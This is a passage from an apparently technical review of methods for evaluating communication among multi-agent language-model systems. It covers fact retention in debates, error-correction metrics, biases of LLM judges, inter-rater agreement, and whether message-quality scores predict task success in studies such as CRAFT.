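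Agreement and loss of facts are separate problems, though. When the researchers told agents to be stubborn, the agents disagreed for longer but still retained about as few facts. On news questions, teams that mixed GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 retained 60% of critical facts, compared with 36% for teams that mixed GPT versions. Wan and colleagues conclude that diversity slows the loss. But teams that used only one of these three models retained 53–56% on average, depending on which agents could message each other, so most of the advantage probably comes from including models that retain more facts anyway.

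A low retention score does not necessarily mean that the discussion was bad. A fact counts as lost if no agent restates it in the latest round, even if the agents discussed it earlier and took it into account. A measure of concision would count restating a fact that everyone knows as waste. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet separate useful summarising from harmful loss.

Their retention score for individual agents is also flawed because it compares an agent's output with the facts that agent started with, so learning from others lowers the score. An agent that keeps its own four facts and adds four from its partners scores 4/8, the same as an agent that forgets two of its four and learns nothing. The team-level figures in the table avoid this problem because they pool all the agents' facts.

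To find out whether the losses mattered, the researchers asked GPT-5 whether the surviving facts would give a misleading picture of the original issue. It rated them misleading for 31% of the moral dilemmas and 34% of the news questions after one round, and for 65% and 58% after three. The researchers also gave groups some less controversial moral cases that a single model had judged correctly from the full background, and the groups misjudged 19% of them. Some of these errors might also have appeared if the single model had tried again, because the test included only cases it had got right the first time.

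In another test, one agent received false information based on the news article. The falsehood appeared in 59% of the groups' final outputs, although GPT-4.1 recognised every such falsehood when given the whole article.

### Correcting wrong agents without misleading right ones

When a question has a known answer, an evaluator can record which agents changed from wrong to right and which from right to wrong. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, did this with logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth; knaves, who always lie; and spies, who may do either. Teams of three or four agents debated the role of one character at a time, and each agent could then revise its answer.

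Agents in a correct majority gave the right answer after the debate more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, its members corrected themselves much less often: 34.4% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5-mini and 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one team. The first figure means little without the others, because an agent that always followed the majority would be right 100% of the time in a correct majority and 0% in a wrong one. Flash-Lite came close to this pattern.

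Debate still helped overall. The share of individual agents that solved a whole four-character puzzle rose from 35% to 77%. The teams' joint answers improved even more, from 17% to 69%, but a supervising model such as GPT-5 settled ties, which may account for part of that gain. Wu and colleagues estimated that overturning a wrong majority, though rare, contributed more to the final score than any other kind of change, especially in larger puzzles.

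A method called TrueMAD, published in October 2026, tries to make such corrections more common. In ordinary debate, every agent reads all the others' answers and revises its own. Bao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Sharing*, add a step in which each agent first writes advice to each of the others about their specific reasoning. They summarise the effect as a ratio, which they call Correction Preference Lift:

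CPL = P(wrong → right) / P(right → wrong)

The first probability is the chance that a wrong agent becomes right in the next round, and the second is the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the advice raised the ratio from 0.85 to 1.96. In a version of debate where agents use different reasoning strategies, it raised the ratio from 0.80 to 1.01.

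A ratio below 1 sounds as if debate does more harm than good, but that depends on how many agents are right already. If a share a of the agents is right, accuracy rises in the next round when

(1 − a) × P(wrong → right) > a × P(right → wrong)

which means that CPL has to exceed a / (1 − a). A single model solved about 23% of the AIME problems, so any ratio above 0.30 would improve on that. Ordinary debate, with a ratio of 0.85, did raise accuracy to 30%. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, a single model was right 77% of the time, and the ratio would have to exceed 3.4. Evaluators should therefore report the two probabilities and the initial accuracy along with the ratio.

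Bao and colleagues also measured the rate at which agents leave a wrong majority minus the rate at which they leave a right one, and how often at least one other agent joins a lone correct agent among four by the next round. Both measures improved on all three benchmarks. This is better evidence than a fall in conformity alone, because agents that changed their answers at random would also leave wrong majorities.

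The advice raised individual agents' accuracy by 3.6 points on average, but it requires many more model calls. In ordinary debate, four agents make 20 calls over five rounds, and advising every partner before each revision adds 48. To check whether the extra calls explained the gain, the researchers used the same number for general notes about the discussion or for agents' criticism of their own answers. TrueMAD outperformed these controls by 2.6 and 3.2 points on average, respectively. This supports the value of directed advice, although the controls matched the number of calls but not tokens.

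### Scoring the process of a debate

Many group discussions concern questions with no agreed answer, so an evaluator can't count corrections. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, score how positions move instead. Each agent states a position x from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) in each round, and a language model rates its reasoning with a score q from 0 to 1. How far to trust such ratings is a question for the next section. With A agents and T rounds, the four process measures are:

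- Engagement: Σ q|xₜ − xₜ₋₁| / [A(T − 1)], summed over agents and rounds. This is the average change of position, weighted by the quality of the reasoning.
- Responsiveness: the share of updates that move an agent closer to the others' previous average position, again weighted by reasoning quality.
- Influence asymmetry: 1 − H(p) / log A, where p is each agent's share of the occasions on which others moved toward it.
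- Balance: (1 − largest one-round fall in disagreement / total fall) × [1 − V / (T − 2)], where V is the number of times disagreement switched between rising and falling.

If two agents adopt the first agent's position in a single round, influence asymmetry is 1, its maximum, and balance is 0. These two measures therefore flag copying that would raise a consensus score. They would also flag cases where the first agent had decisive private evidence and the others were right to accept it. Pitre and colleagues intend the measures for discussions in which every agent should have an equal say, so the measures don't suit the server example, where only one agent knows the answer.

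The researchers tested the measures on debates about city planning and politics between agents based on GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each subject, people compared 60 pairs of transcripts and chose the better discussion. The table shows how often each score favoured the same transcript as the people did, where 50% is chance:

| Score | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 48–53% |
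| Consensus | 51–57% |
| Overall rating by a language model | 56–63% |
| Four process measures combined | 70–75% |

The process measures clearly did better than consensus, but the comparison favoured them because people were told to consider engagement, responsiveness, fairness of influence and coherence, which are close to what the measures calculate. The result shows that the formulas capture these properties reasonably well, but people free to choose their own criteria might prefer different discussions.

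Pitre and colleagues also used 100 multiple-choice questions with known answers. When the initial majority was wrong, 74% of debates with high process scores reached the right answer, compared with 40% of those with low scores. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, because a group can't recover from a wrong majority unless agents change their answers, and on these questions engagement is measured by counting those changes. At very high scores, accuracy levelled off or fell because agents changed their minds too readily.

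### Talking well and reasoning together

In *The Deliberative Deficit* (August 2026), Flechtner raises a broader objection to procedural scores, which rate qualities such as respect, justification and engagement. These scores don't measure whether agents reason together. Language models are good at producing polite, well-justified discussion, so they may score well without integrating anyone's reasons.

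Flechtner's evidence comes from 1,980 runs with groups of five agents, on 12 topics that citizens' assemblies had debated. On an automated score for the quality of discussion, the agents averaged 2.94 out of 4 and people in a comparable event 2.98. To measure reasoning, the study used the Deliberative Reason Index from political science. Each participant rates a list of considerations and ranks a list of policies, before and after the discussion. For every pair of participants, ρ(C) is the correlation between their ratings and ρ(P) the correlation between their rankings:

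DRI = 1 − 2 × average of |ρ(C) − ρ(P)|

Two people score 1 if they disagree about the policies as much as they disagree about the considerations. If their ratings of the considerations have a correlation of 0.8 but their rankings of the policies have a correlation of only 0.2, they score −0.2. The index can therefore rise without any increase in consensus.

Discussion raised the index by about 0.10 for people. For agents with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, it rose by about 0.03 more than when they only repeated the survey, and the interval for that difference included zero. The agents also started with about a third of the diversity of views found among people. Flechtner measures diversity separately because the index does not detect copying, and agents with identical ratings and rankings score a perfect 1. Giving agents contrasting values based on real survey responses made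 them more diverse than people, but it did not improve the index in a small trial of 60 discussions.

The objection applies most directly to peer references, variety of wording and ratings of how agents engage. It applies less to fact retention, which depends on which facts remain in the discussion, not on how polite the agents are. A courteous group that drops the only fact against its conclusion will score lower. But retention alone doesn't answer the objection, since agents can repeat every fact and still ignore them all when they decide.

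An evaluator can check for this by adapting the replacement test described earlier to change a critical fact in one agent's private information and rerun the whole discussion. In the connector example, where one agent knows the order and another the delivery, changing either agent's fact should reverse the answer. On a question of policy or ethics, people may disagree about how much a fact should matter. The test can then show that the group used the fact, but not that it gave the fact the right weight.

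## Scoring messages with language models and human raters

Many of the measures described so far require a list of the facts that matter to the receiver. An evaluator can write that list for eight servers or a maze, but not for an open-ended task. Suppose one agent has inspected a customer database and another is planning how to move it to new servers. Many plans would work, so nobody can list in advance what a good message about the database has to contain. Instead, a rater has to read and judge each message. The rater can be a person or an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's messages against written criteria.

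LLM judges are cheap enough to use on every message in a large test. *CRAFT* uses three, and the process measures of debate use one to rate each agent's reasoning. But LLM judges make systematic errors, so an evaluator has to test a judge before relying on its scores.

### Writing the criteria

A request to rate informativeness from 1 to 5 leaves the judge to decide what the word means and where a 3 ends and a 4 begins. The evaluator can instead ask yes-or-no questions about things a reader could point to in the text:

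| Quality | Question about a message on the database |
|---|---|
| Informativeness | Does it state a constraint on the move that is not in the receiver's notes? |
| Concision | Leaving aside confirmations, does every sentence contain something new to the receiver? |
| Calibration | Does it mark as uncertain each figure that the sender's notes call an estimate? |
| Clarity | Could the receiver tell what every "it" and "this" refers to? |

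Each question should cover one thing. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, told their judges to answer "no" if any part of a criterion failed. Under that rule, a "no" on a two-part criterion doesn't show which part failed.

A rubric of broad headings may do little to improve a model's agreement with human raters. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five models choose the better of two answers in 400 comparisons that people had already made. When Soumik also asked the models to score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5, their agreement with people changed by −1.0 to +2.2 percentage points. None of these changes was statistically significant. The experiment did not include narrower yes-or-no questions.

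Asking a judge all the questions in one request is cheaper than sending each separately and probably no less accurate, as long as the judge answers each question separately. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had 12 models compare 2,205 pairs of answers on five criteria and checked the verdicts against people's. Asking about each criterion in its own request made almost no difference on average. When the judges also had to explain their verdicts, separate requests lowered every judge's agreement with people, by an average of 3.0 points on a 100-point scale.

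### What the judge should see

The judge needs all the earlier messages and any other information the receiver had. Without them, it can't tell that "use the usual window" is clear to a receiver that has already read "the usual window is Sunday at 2 a.m." The judge also needs the sender's evidence, to check whether it supports the message, and what information the sender had about the receiver, to avoid penalising repetition the sender couldn't have avoided.

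The judge should not see any later message or whether the task succeeded, because a good result can make an ordinary message look better. If the result influences the scores, the evaluator can't use them as independent evidence that good messages lead to success.

### Preference for length

In Mikhailov and colleagues' comparisons, people chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time and the judges chose it 64.9%. On overall quality, the gap was close to zero when the answers differed in length by less than 25%, but 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long. Longer answers also tend to differ in content, so these figures don't isolate the effect of length.

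Soumik isolated length bias by having a model expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Another 25 pairs compared a complete answer with a version cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges, including those that favoured padding, chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

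To test whether a judge rewards length, an evaluator can double the length of each message in a sample without changing the facts. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes a prompt for having a model add relevant but redundant sentences and no new information. The judge then scores both versions. Its answers about facts should stay the same, and its scores for concision should fall. If the share of messages that "state a constraint not in the receiver's notes" rises from 60% to 70% after padding, the judge is rewarding length. As a control, the evaluator deletes a needed fact from each original message and checks that the judge detects the omission.

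The same idea can be reversed to measure concision. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes ConCISE, a method that shortens an answer and treats the deleted text as redundant if an LLM judge finds that the meaning survived.

### Preference for its own style

Mikhailov and colleagues tested 12 pairings of a judge with a model from the same family. In nine of them, the judge favoured that model's answers by 5.2 to 11.0 points, compared with people and unrelated judges. However, not all models favour their own output. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that 8 of 20 models did, 9 disfavoured it and 3 were close to neutral.

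A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) warns. Pombal and colleagues dealt with this by using criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas". Among the criteria that an answer failed, they counted how often the judge wrongly passed it:

self-preference ratio = rate of wrong passes for the judge's own answers / rate for unrelated models' answers

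A judge that wrongly passes 30% of its own failed outputs and 20% of other models' failed outputs has a self-preference ratio of 1.5. On instruction-following tasks, 11 of 12 judges had a ratio above 1, although the difference was statistically significant for only two. Judges showed much less self-preference when applying yes-or-no criteria than when choosing between two answers.

On medical conversations, where many criteria are subjective, self-preference shifted scores by up to about 10 points out of 100 relative to a majority vote of five judges. Communication criteria were more prone to it than accuracy criteria, so ratings of messages may be especially vulnerable.

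Hiding the author's name from a language model judge is sensible, but it does not stop the judge from favouring its own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' identities removed only about 8% of this bias, perhaps because the judges favoured a familiar style or familiar kinds of evidence.

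An evaluator can test for self-preference by comparing the judge with outside judges on the same messages. For example, the judge might answer "yes" for 80% of its own model's messages and 65% of other models' messages, while the outside judges answer "yes" for 72% and 62%. The judge's rate is then 8 points higher than theirs on its own model's messages and 3 points higher on the others, so its self-preference is 5 points. The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a model family that none of the agents belongs to.

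In Pombal and colleagues' study, a majority vote among a panel of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Judges on a panel can also make the same errors. Mikhailov and colleagues' five best judges unanimously gave a verdict that people rejected in 8.9% of cases, and their majority vote was slightly less accurate than the best single judge.

### Preference for fluent and formatted text

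Soumik also gave the judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four of the five judges strongly preferred the formatted version, with bias scores of 0.40 to 0.76, while the fifth, GPT-4o, scored 0.10. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while the same four judges chose it 73–97% of the time. The human sample is small, but the gap is large enough to distort a comparison between agents that format their messages differently.

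Attractive wording can also lead judges to pick a worse answer. On 200 pairs designed so that the worse answer looked appealing, the five judges picked the better one only 67–84% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step before choosing raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74% to 87% but made little difference to the others.

A judge's explanations can mislead in the same way. Mikhailov and colleagues asked people to read a judge's explanations for verdicts that disagreed with human verdicts. The explanation clearly supported the judge's verdict in 87% of cases, so a coherent explanation is poor evidence that a score is right.

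To test for these preferences, the evaluator can write the same facts as a list and as a sentence. The judge should give the same answers for both. The evaluator can then pair a terse, correct message ("orders table last, copy about 4 h, estimate") with a polished one that gets a fact wrong, and ask whether the evidence supports every fact in each. If the judge answers "yes" more often for the polished message, it is responding to style.

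### Sensitivity to the wording of the prompt

A judge may change its verdict when the evaluator asks the same question in different words. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured this with 25 judges and 880 items. For example, one prompt asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and another whether it was "accurate". Each judge also received the same prompt twice, because some disagreement would occur without any rewording:

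cost of rewording = agreement between identical prompts − agreement between different wordings

Claude Haiku gave the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time with identical prompts and 79.2% of the time with different wordings, so rewording cost 20.6 points. The table shows the averages:

| Task | Possible answers | Cost of rewording (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
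| Say whether a statement is correct | Yes or no | 5.7 |
| Choose the better of two responses | A or B | 4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 |

These averages exclude judges that repeated their ratings less than 90% of the time on a task when given identical prompts, because such inconsistency can hide the effect of rewording. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, repeated its coherence rating only 67% of the time, so rewording the prompt lowered its agreement by just 5.4 points, which made the judge look more stable than it was.

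The results favour yes-or-no questions over ratings, but the five-point scale doesn't fully explain why. Coherence still had the highest cost when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced its ratings to two categories. "Coherent" is a vague criterion on any scale, so a yes-or-no question about it may be almost as unstable as a rating.

An evaluator can run the same test on a sample of messages. If rewording the prompt moves an agent's average score by four points, a three-point lead over another agent is weak evidence that it communicates better. Newer judges also need testing. When the prompt was reworded, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.2 points on coherence and Qwen 3.8 27B lost 20.8.

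### Agreement beyond chance

To check a judge against people, an evaluator has both label the same messages. Suppose two raters each label 100 messages as informative or not, with these results:

| | Rater B: informative | Rater B: not informative |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: informative | 60 | 10 |
| Rater A: not informative | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 messages. But each calls 70% of the messages informative, so they would often agree even if they labelled messages at random in those proportions. The expected agreement is

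0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

Cohen's kappa measures how far they get from chance agreement to perfect agreement:

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if almost every message gets the same label. For example, if two raters each call 95 of 100 messages informative and agree on 92, kappa is only 0.16, because chance alone would produce agreement on about 90. The evaluator should therefore publish kappa along with the number of messages that received each of the four possible pairs of labels.

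Mikhailov and colleagues' five best judges had an average kappa of 0.46 with each other and 0.28 with people, so agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. The 0.28 is hard to interpret because only one person labelled each comparison before a reviewer checked it, and there is no measure of how well two people would have agreed. Always giving the most common human label would have been right 66.0% of the time, and only one of the 12 judges did better.

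### Labelling adherence to Grice's maxims

Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) introduced an auditing framework in *Not What, But How* that uses an LLM judge to label whether a response follows each of Grice's maxims. They applied it to three open models' answers to about 376,000 questions from Reddit. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, had a separate prompt for each maxim. For quantity, for example, it labeled whether the answer omitted critical information, gave the right amount or included unnecessary details.

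Two people then checked 150 of the labelled answers. The kappa values in this table are calculated from the published figures and measure how well the two people agreed about whether the judge's label was correct:

| Maxim | Labels accepted by person 1 | Labels accepted by person 2 | Kappa between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 94% | 92% | about 0.3 |
| Quantity | 71% | 82% | about 0.6 |
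| Relation | 51% | 73% | about 0.5 |
| Manner | 71% | 84% | about 0.5 |

Quality labels have the highest acceptance and the lowest kappa, since both raters accepted nearly all of them. Pawar and colleagues did not report kappa because their labels were so unevenly distributed. Relation labels are the least reliable, and one rater rejected almost half of them.

Even the high figures may overstate the judge's accuracy. Both people saw the judge's label before deciding whether it was correct, which may have encouraged them to accept it. All the answers they checked came from Llama-3.1-8B, which was also the judge. A Gemma judge given the same prompts agreed with the Llama judge 73% of the time.

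The quality label also does not measure whether an answer is true. Under Grice's maxim, speakers should not say what they believe to be false, but the judge's instructions define adherence as giving explanations and violation as guessing or stating facts without explanation. So "east, rack A, new, because the maintenance log lists it as new" counts as adherence even if there is no such log, while a correct "east, rack A, old" counts as a violation. The judge is given only the question and the answer, so it has no evidence to check either message against. Pawar and colleagues state that their labels do not assess factual correctness.

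### Measures that need no judge or reference answer

Another approach is to calculate scores from the conversation itself. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MPCEVAL*, developed a set of such measures for conversations among three or more participants. Once the evaluator has fixed the settings, the same conversation always gets the same score, which avoids the problem of prompt wording. One of the measures is

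lexical novelty rate = terms in the message that are absent from recent turns / all terms in the message

A rate near 0 suggests repetition, a rate near 1 suggests a change of subject, and about 0.5 counts as a good balance. Other measures estimate how far a message's meaning is from that of recent turns, how much the message expands the topic, and how likely its type (such as an answer) is given the types of the preceding messages.

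Like lexical density, the novelty rate penalises useful repetition. If the receiver asks "Is it rack A or rack B?", the reply "rack A" scores 0 but carries 1 bit of information.

An example from the paper shows a more serious limitation. A group has four cards showing 5, 6, N and A, and must decide which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is A and 5. One participant has suggested turning all the odd and even numbers. The table compares a model's next message, which gives the correct solution and explains it, with a person's actual reply: "hm why the odd numbers".

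| Measure | Model's message | Person's message |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical novelty, adjusted for meaning and rarity | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Distance in meaning from the closest recent turn | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Fit of the message type | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Topic expansion | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Engagement, scored by an LLM judge | 2.70 | 1.00 |

None of these measures depends on whether the solution is right. Changing "5" to "6" in the model's message would make it wrong but probably leave every score almost unchanged. The person's question scores zero for its type, although it could lead the group to discuss the card that people tend to overlook.

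Computed measures can also favour the style of language models. On these group puzzles, the average probability that a language model gives to the words of a message was 0.23 for people's messages and 0.84 for the models'. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this and other differences that human conversation should not serve as a universal standard. But the differences could equally mean that some of the measures do not capture quality. The researchers leave controlled comparisons with human ratings to future work.

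### What to report

An evaluator who uses an LLM judge should publish the judge's exact version and the full prompt. The judge should score each message several times, under at least two prompt wordings, and the report should give the share of answers that changed and the number of refusals and unreadable answers. In Mikhailov and colleagues' main test, the judges followed the required format only 76.9% of the time, although a program could recover a verdict from 90.5% of the expected answers.

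At least two people should label a random sample of messages without seeing the judge's answers. With 100 messages and 80% agreement between the judge and a human rater, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so a sample this small can identify a bad judge but can't separate two fairly good ones. The judge's rate of agreement with the raters should be compared with the raters' rate of agreement with each other.

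The report should also show the disagreements between raters, with examples. In the table of 100 messages, suppose rater A is the judge and rater B is a person. Both call 70% of the messages informative, so their averages match, but they disagree about 20 messages. If the ten that only the judge called informative are mostly long, the judge probably favors long messages, and its average could be wrong for an agent that writes longer ones.

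## Checking whether quality scores predict task success

A judge can agree with human raters about which messages are good even if those messages don't affect the task's outcome. An evaluator therefore also has to check whether messages that score higher lead to better results. Correlating scores with outcomes is the easiest check, but the correlation can have other causes. Rewriting messages and rerunning the receiving agent on the new versions takes more work but gives much better evidence.

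### Turns, games and models

An evaluator can check whether quality scores predict success by comparing turns, games or models. Comparing turns shows whether the receiver's next action is more often right after a high-scoring message, but it misses advice that helps only later. Comparing games includes those later effects, though an easy game may produce both good messages and a good result. Comparing models is most useful to someone choosing a model, but it leaves few data points. Fifteen models that each play 20 games of 20 turns produce up to 6,000 turns but only 15 averages. With 15 averages, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.51 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

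General ability can also produce a correlation. A stronger model may write better messages and also reason better about the task, even if its partner ignores the messages. If the evaluator knows how well each model does alone with all the facts, a partial correlation removes the part of the relationship that this solo score explains:

r(Q, T | A) = [r(Q, T) − r(Q, A) × r(T, A)] / √([1 − r(Q, A)²] × [1 − r(T, A)²])

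Suppose message quality has a correlation of 0.60 with team success and 0.80 with solo ability, and solo ability has a correlation of 0.75 with team success. The partial correlation between quality and success, controlling for ability, is zero because its numerator is 0.60 − 0.80 × 0.75 = 0. Solo ability therefore accounts for the whole correlation between quality and success. Comparing different messages from the same sender in the same situation is safer, because the sender's ability is then constant.

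### Better messages and less progress in CRAFT

*CRAFT*, from March 2026, compared message quality with outcomes at both the turn and model level. The task is the building game described earlier, in which three directors each see one side of a target structure and instruct a builder. One to three directors speak in each turn, and every game starts with an empty board and lasts up to 20 turns. *CRAFT* tested 15 models as directors, seven proprietary and eight open-weight, on 20 structures of 21 to 25 blocks.

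The builder was always GPT-4o-mini. To reduce the effect of the builder's own reasoning, the researchers showed it up to five moves per turn that a program had verified as correct and told it to choose the one a director seemed to be describing.

GPT-4o-mini also served as the judge, with a separate set of yes-or-no questions for each of three scores:

- Private reasoning: for example, whether the director's hidden notes identify a missing block and its layer.
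- Individual messages: for example, whether a message adds something new and focuses on what only that director can see.
- Joint sufficiency: for example, whether the turn's messages together would let a rational builder select a correct move.

| Average | Proprietary models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | 0.829 | 0.658 |
| Individual messages | 0.642 | 0.502 |
| Joint sufficiency | 0.452 | 0.499 |
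| Progress | 0.387 | 0.525 |

Progress combines three measures of how closely the final board matches the target. The judge rated the proprietary models higher on reasoning and individual messages, but their teams built less. Across the 15 models, the score for individual messages correlated at −0.60 with progress. Within games, that score did not distinguish successful turns from failed ones, but joint sufficiency was much lower in turns where the builder went wrong.

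The researchers attribute the lower progress to removals. A director that focuses on what only it can see often notices something on its wall that looks wrong and asks the builder to remove it. On average, proprietary directors asked for removals about 26 percentage points more often than the board required, while open-weight directors were within two points of the required rate.

Removals use up moves, and the builder has only 20. If it spends eight removing correct blocks and the other 12 placing correct ones, it ends up just four placements ahead. Removal requests can also be impossible to carry out. In one game, two Qwen-32B directors kept asking the builder to remove an orange block from the bottom layer, although the block was in the layer above. The builder tried and failed in three of five turns, while its list of correct moves included placing a green block elsewhere.

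The researchers support this chain by comparing how well each factor predicts progress. The focus on a director's unique view explains 33% of the variation in progress between models, and excess removals explain 61%. Together they explain 63%, so the focus on unique views adds almost nothing once removals are included. The researchers conclude that excess removals fully account for the link between unique-view messages and poor progress.

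### Testing that conclusion

Fifteen models are too few to support this chain. The gaps between the two groups in message quality and progress are both about 0.14, with standard errors of about 0.07, so neither is statistically significant when each model counts as one data point. The correlation of −0.60 has a 95% interval from about −0.85 to −0.13. It also depends heavily on which models the calculation includes, as these correlations from the published averages show:

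| Models included | Correlation between individual-message score and progress |
|---|---|
| All 15 | −0.60 |
| Seven proprietary | −0.69 |
| Proprietary without Gemini-3-Flash | −0.01 |
| Eight open-weight | +0.22 |
| Open-weight without DeepSeek-V2-Lite | −0.49 |

Within each group, removing one model changes the picture completely. The data therefore don't show that a model's progress falls as its messages improve.

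The evidence for the role of removals is weak for similar reasons. After controlling for removals, the focus on unique views still had a correlation of −0.25 with progress. This is not significant, but the interval runs from about −0.69 to +0.33, so a substantial direct effect is possible. Among open-weight models, the focus on unique views had no clear link with removals and a weak positive one with progress. The evidence for the chain therefore comes from the seven proprietary models, and the published p-value for their correlation between removals and progress (−0.97, p = 0.006) fits a sample of five rather than seven. The order of events is also uncertain, because directors have more to correct when the board already contains errors.

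The groups also played under different conditions. Open-weight directors could write at most 512 tokens per turn, while proprietary ones could write up to 2,000 or 3,000. This difference may have affected their reasoning and messages. The proprietary models also ran with a setting that makes their output more random.

A more basic problem is that the builder chose from a list of correct moves. It would have made progress every turn even if it had ignored its directors and picked any move from the list, so messages could slow it down but hardly speed it up. The builder was instructed to ask for clarification if no listed move matched a message, but it did so at most once per model in about 400 turns. When messages were vague or missing, it may have just picked a correct move from the list.

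That could explain the results for Gemini-3-Flash, which made the most progress of any model despite having the lowest scores for individual messages (0.237) and joint sufficiency (0.356). In about a fifth of the cases where the builder credited one of its directors, that director's message was empty, cut off, a dump of board data or a near copy of another message. A run with silent directors would show how much progress the list alone can produce, but *CRAFT* doesn't report one.

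The judge is another weak point. The researchers compared its answers with GPT-4o's instead of with human ones, and the kappas were 0.28 for private reasoning, 0.40 for individual messages and 0.50 for joint sufficiency. The two judges agreed more closely on how the 15 models ranked by average score, but agreement between related models doesn't rule out a shared preference for certain styles.

### Why joint sufficiency partly predicts itself

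Joint sufficiency seems to be the exception in *CRAFT*, because it did track success. But part of that link comes from how the researchers measured joint sufficiency. The judge saw the list of correct moves and the builder's reply explaining its chosen move. One of the judge's six questions was whether the reply showed that the builder understood the directors. The judge could often tell that the builder had gone wrong and give the messages a lower score for that reason.

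Across models, the researchers report a correlation of +0.67 between progress and joint sufficiency, which is based on a single question about whether a rational builder would have enough information to choose a correct move. Averages over all six questions have a correlation of only −0.14 with progress. One reason may be the question about whether vague messages caused a failed move. The published scoring counts every "yes" as 1, so a "yes" to this question raises the directors' score even though it blames them for the failure.

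The evaluator can better test joint sufficiency without a judge, by showing the messages to a fresh receiver and letting it choose a move without seeing a list of correct ones. A program then checks the choice against the correct moves, and several reruns give a success rate to compare with the full-information baseline. Because nobody who knows the original game's outcome assigns this score, the evaluator can then check whether it predicts that outcome.

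### Rewriting messages while everything else stays fixed

*Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) explains that records of past runs can suggest where a change might help but cannot alone establish its effect. To validate a score, the evaluator can use the rerun method described earlier, but rewrite the message to improve one quality rather than remove or swap the message. Suppose rewriting raises the average clarity score from 0.5 to 0.8 and success stays at 60%. If the sample is large enough to detect a useful gain, the clarity score measures something this receiver doesn't need to complete the task.

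Two recent experiments add controls to that method. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) started from 959 saved points and compared the original message with four alternatives: hiding it, replacing it with neutral text of the same word count, changing its sender label, and delivering it after the receiver had committed to its action. A message that arrives after the decision can't affect it, so any apparent effect in that condition is noise. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) replaced a partner's message with an irrelevant sentence in the same format, which separates the effect of the content from the effect of hearing from a partner at all.

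The rewritten text should still read like something the sender would produce. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that handwritten changes to a model's reasoning had little effect on its decisions, while alternative passages the model generated itself had a much larger effect. This may not hold for messages between agents, but the evaluator can avoid the problem by having the sender write several versions and choosing two that differ in the quality of interest.

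Small edits can show which part of a message matters. Gong and colleagues changed the final answer and the sentence stating the conclusion but left the rest of the reasoning intact. This significantly changed the receiver's accuracy in four of nine combinations of model and task. They also added warnings to messages with wrong answers. Telling the receiver exactly where the error was helped most, a general warning helped less, and pointing to the wrong place did not help. Specific and accurate information led to better results in this case, although the researchers had to know the errors in advance.

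More information does not always raise accuracy, however. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, had agents answer questions independently and kept those first answers fixed. Each receiver then reconsidered its answer after seeing nothing new, another agent's answer, or that agent's answer and full reasoning. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on medical questions:

| What the receiver saw | Wrong receivers corrected by a right sender | Right receivers that stayed right despite a wrong sender |
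|---|---|---|
| No message | 6.9% | 98.3% |
| Answer only | 38.8% | 80.2% |
| Answer and reasoning | 80.2% | 42.2% |

On all four benchmarks, sending the full reasoning corrected more errors than sending only the answer, but it also caused more. Estimated accuracy over all the medical questions was 70.3% with no message and 70.9% with full reasoning. Help and harm nearly cancelled out, as in the experiments by Gong and colleagues, so validation should separate cases where the sender was right from cases where it was wrong.

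Messages of equal length can also differ greatly in value. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested the notes one agent leaves for the next. A new agent that could read the full record did about as well as the agent that produced it. Replacing the record with a 300-character note lowered the next agent's score by 0.72 to 0.92 marks when the writer could consult the full record. When the writer had only an earlier note and its own experience, a note of the same length lowered the score further, by 1.82 marks with gpt-6.1-sol and by 1.08 with gpt-6-astra. This comparison used the environments with the largest losses, so a typical loss would be smaller.

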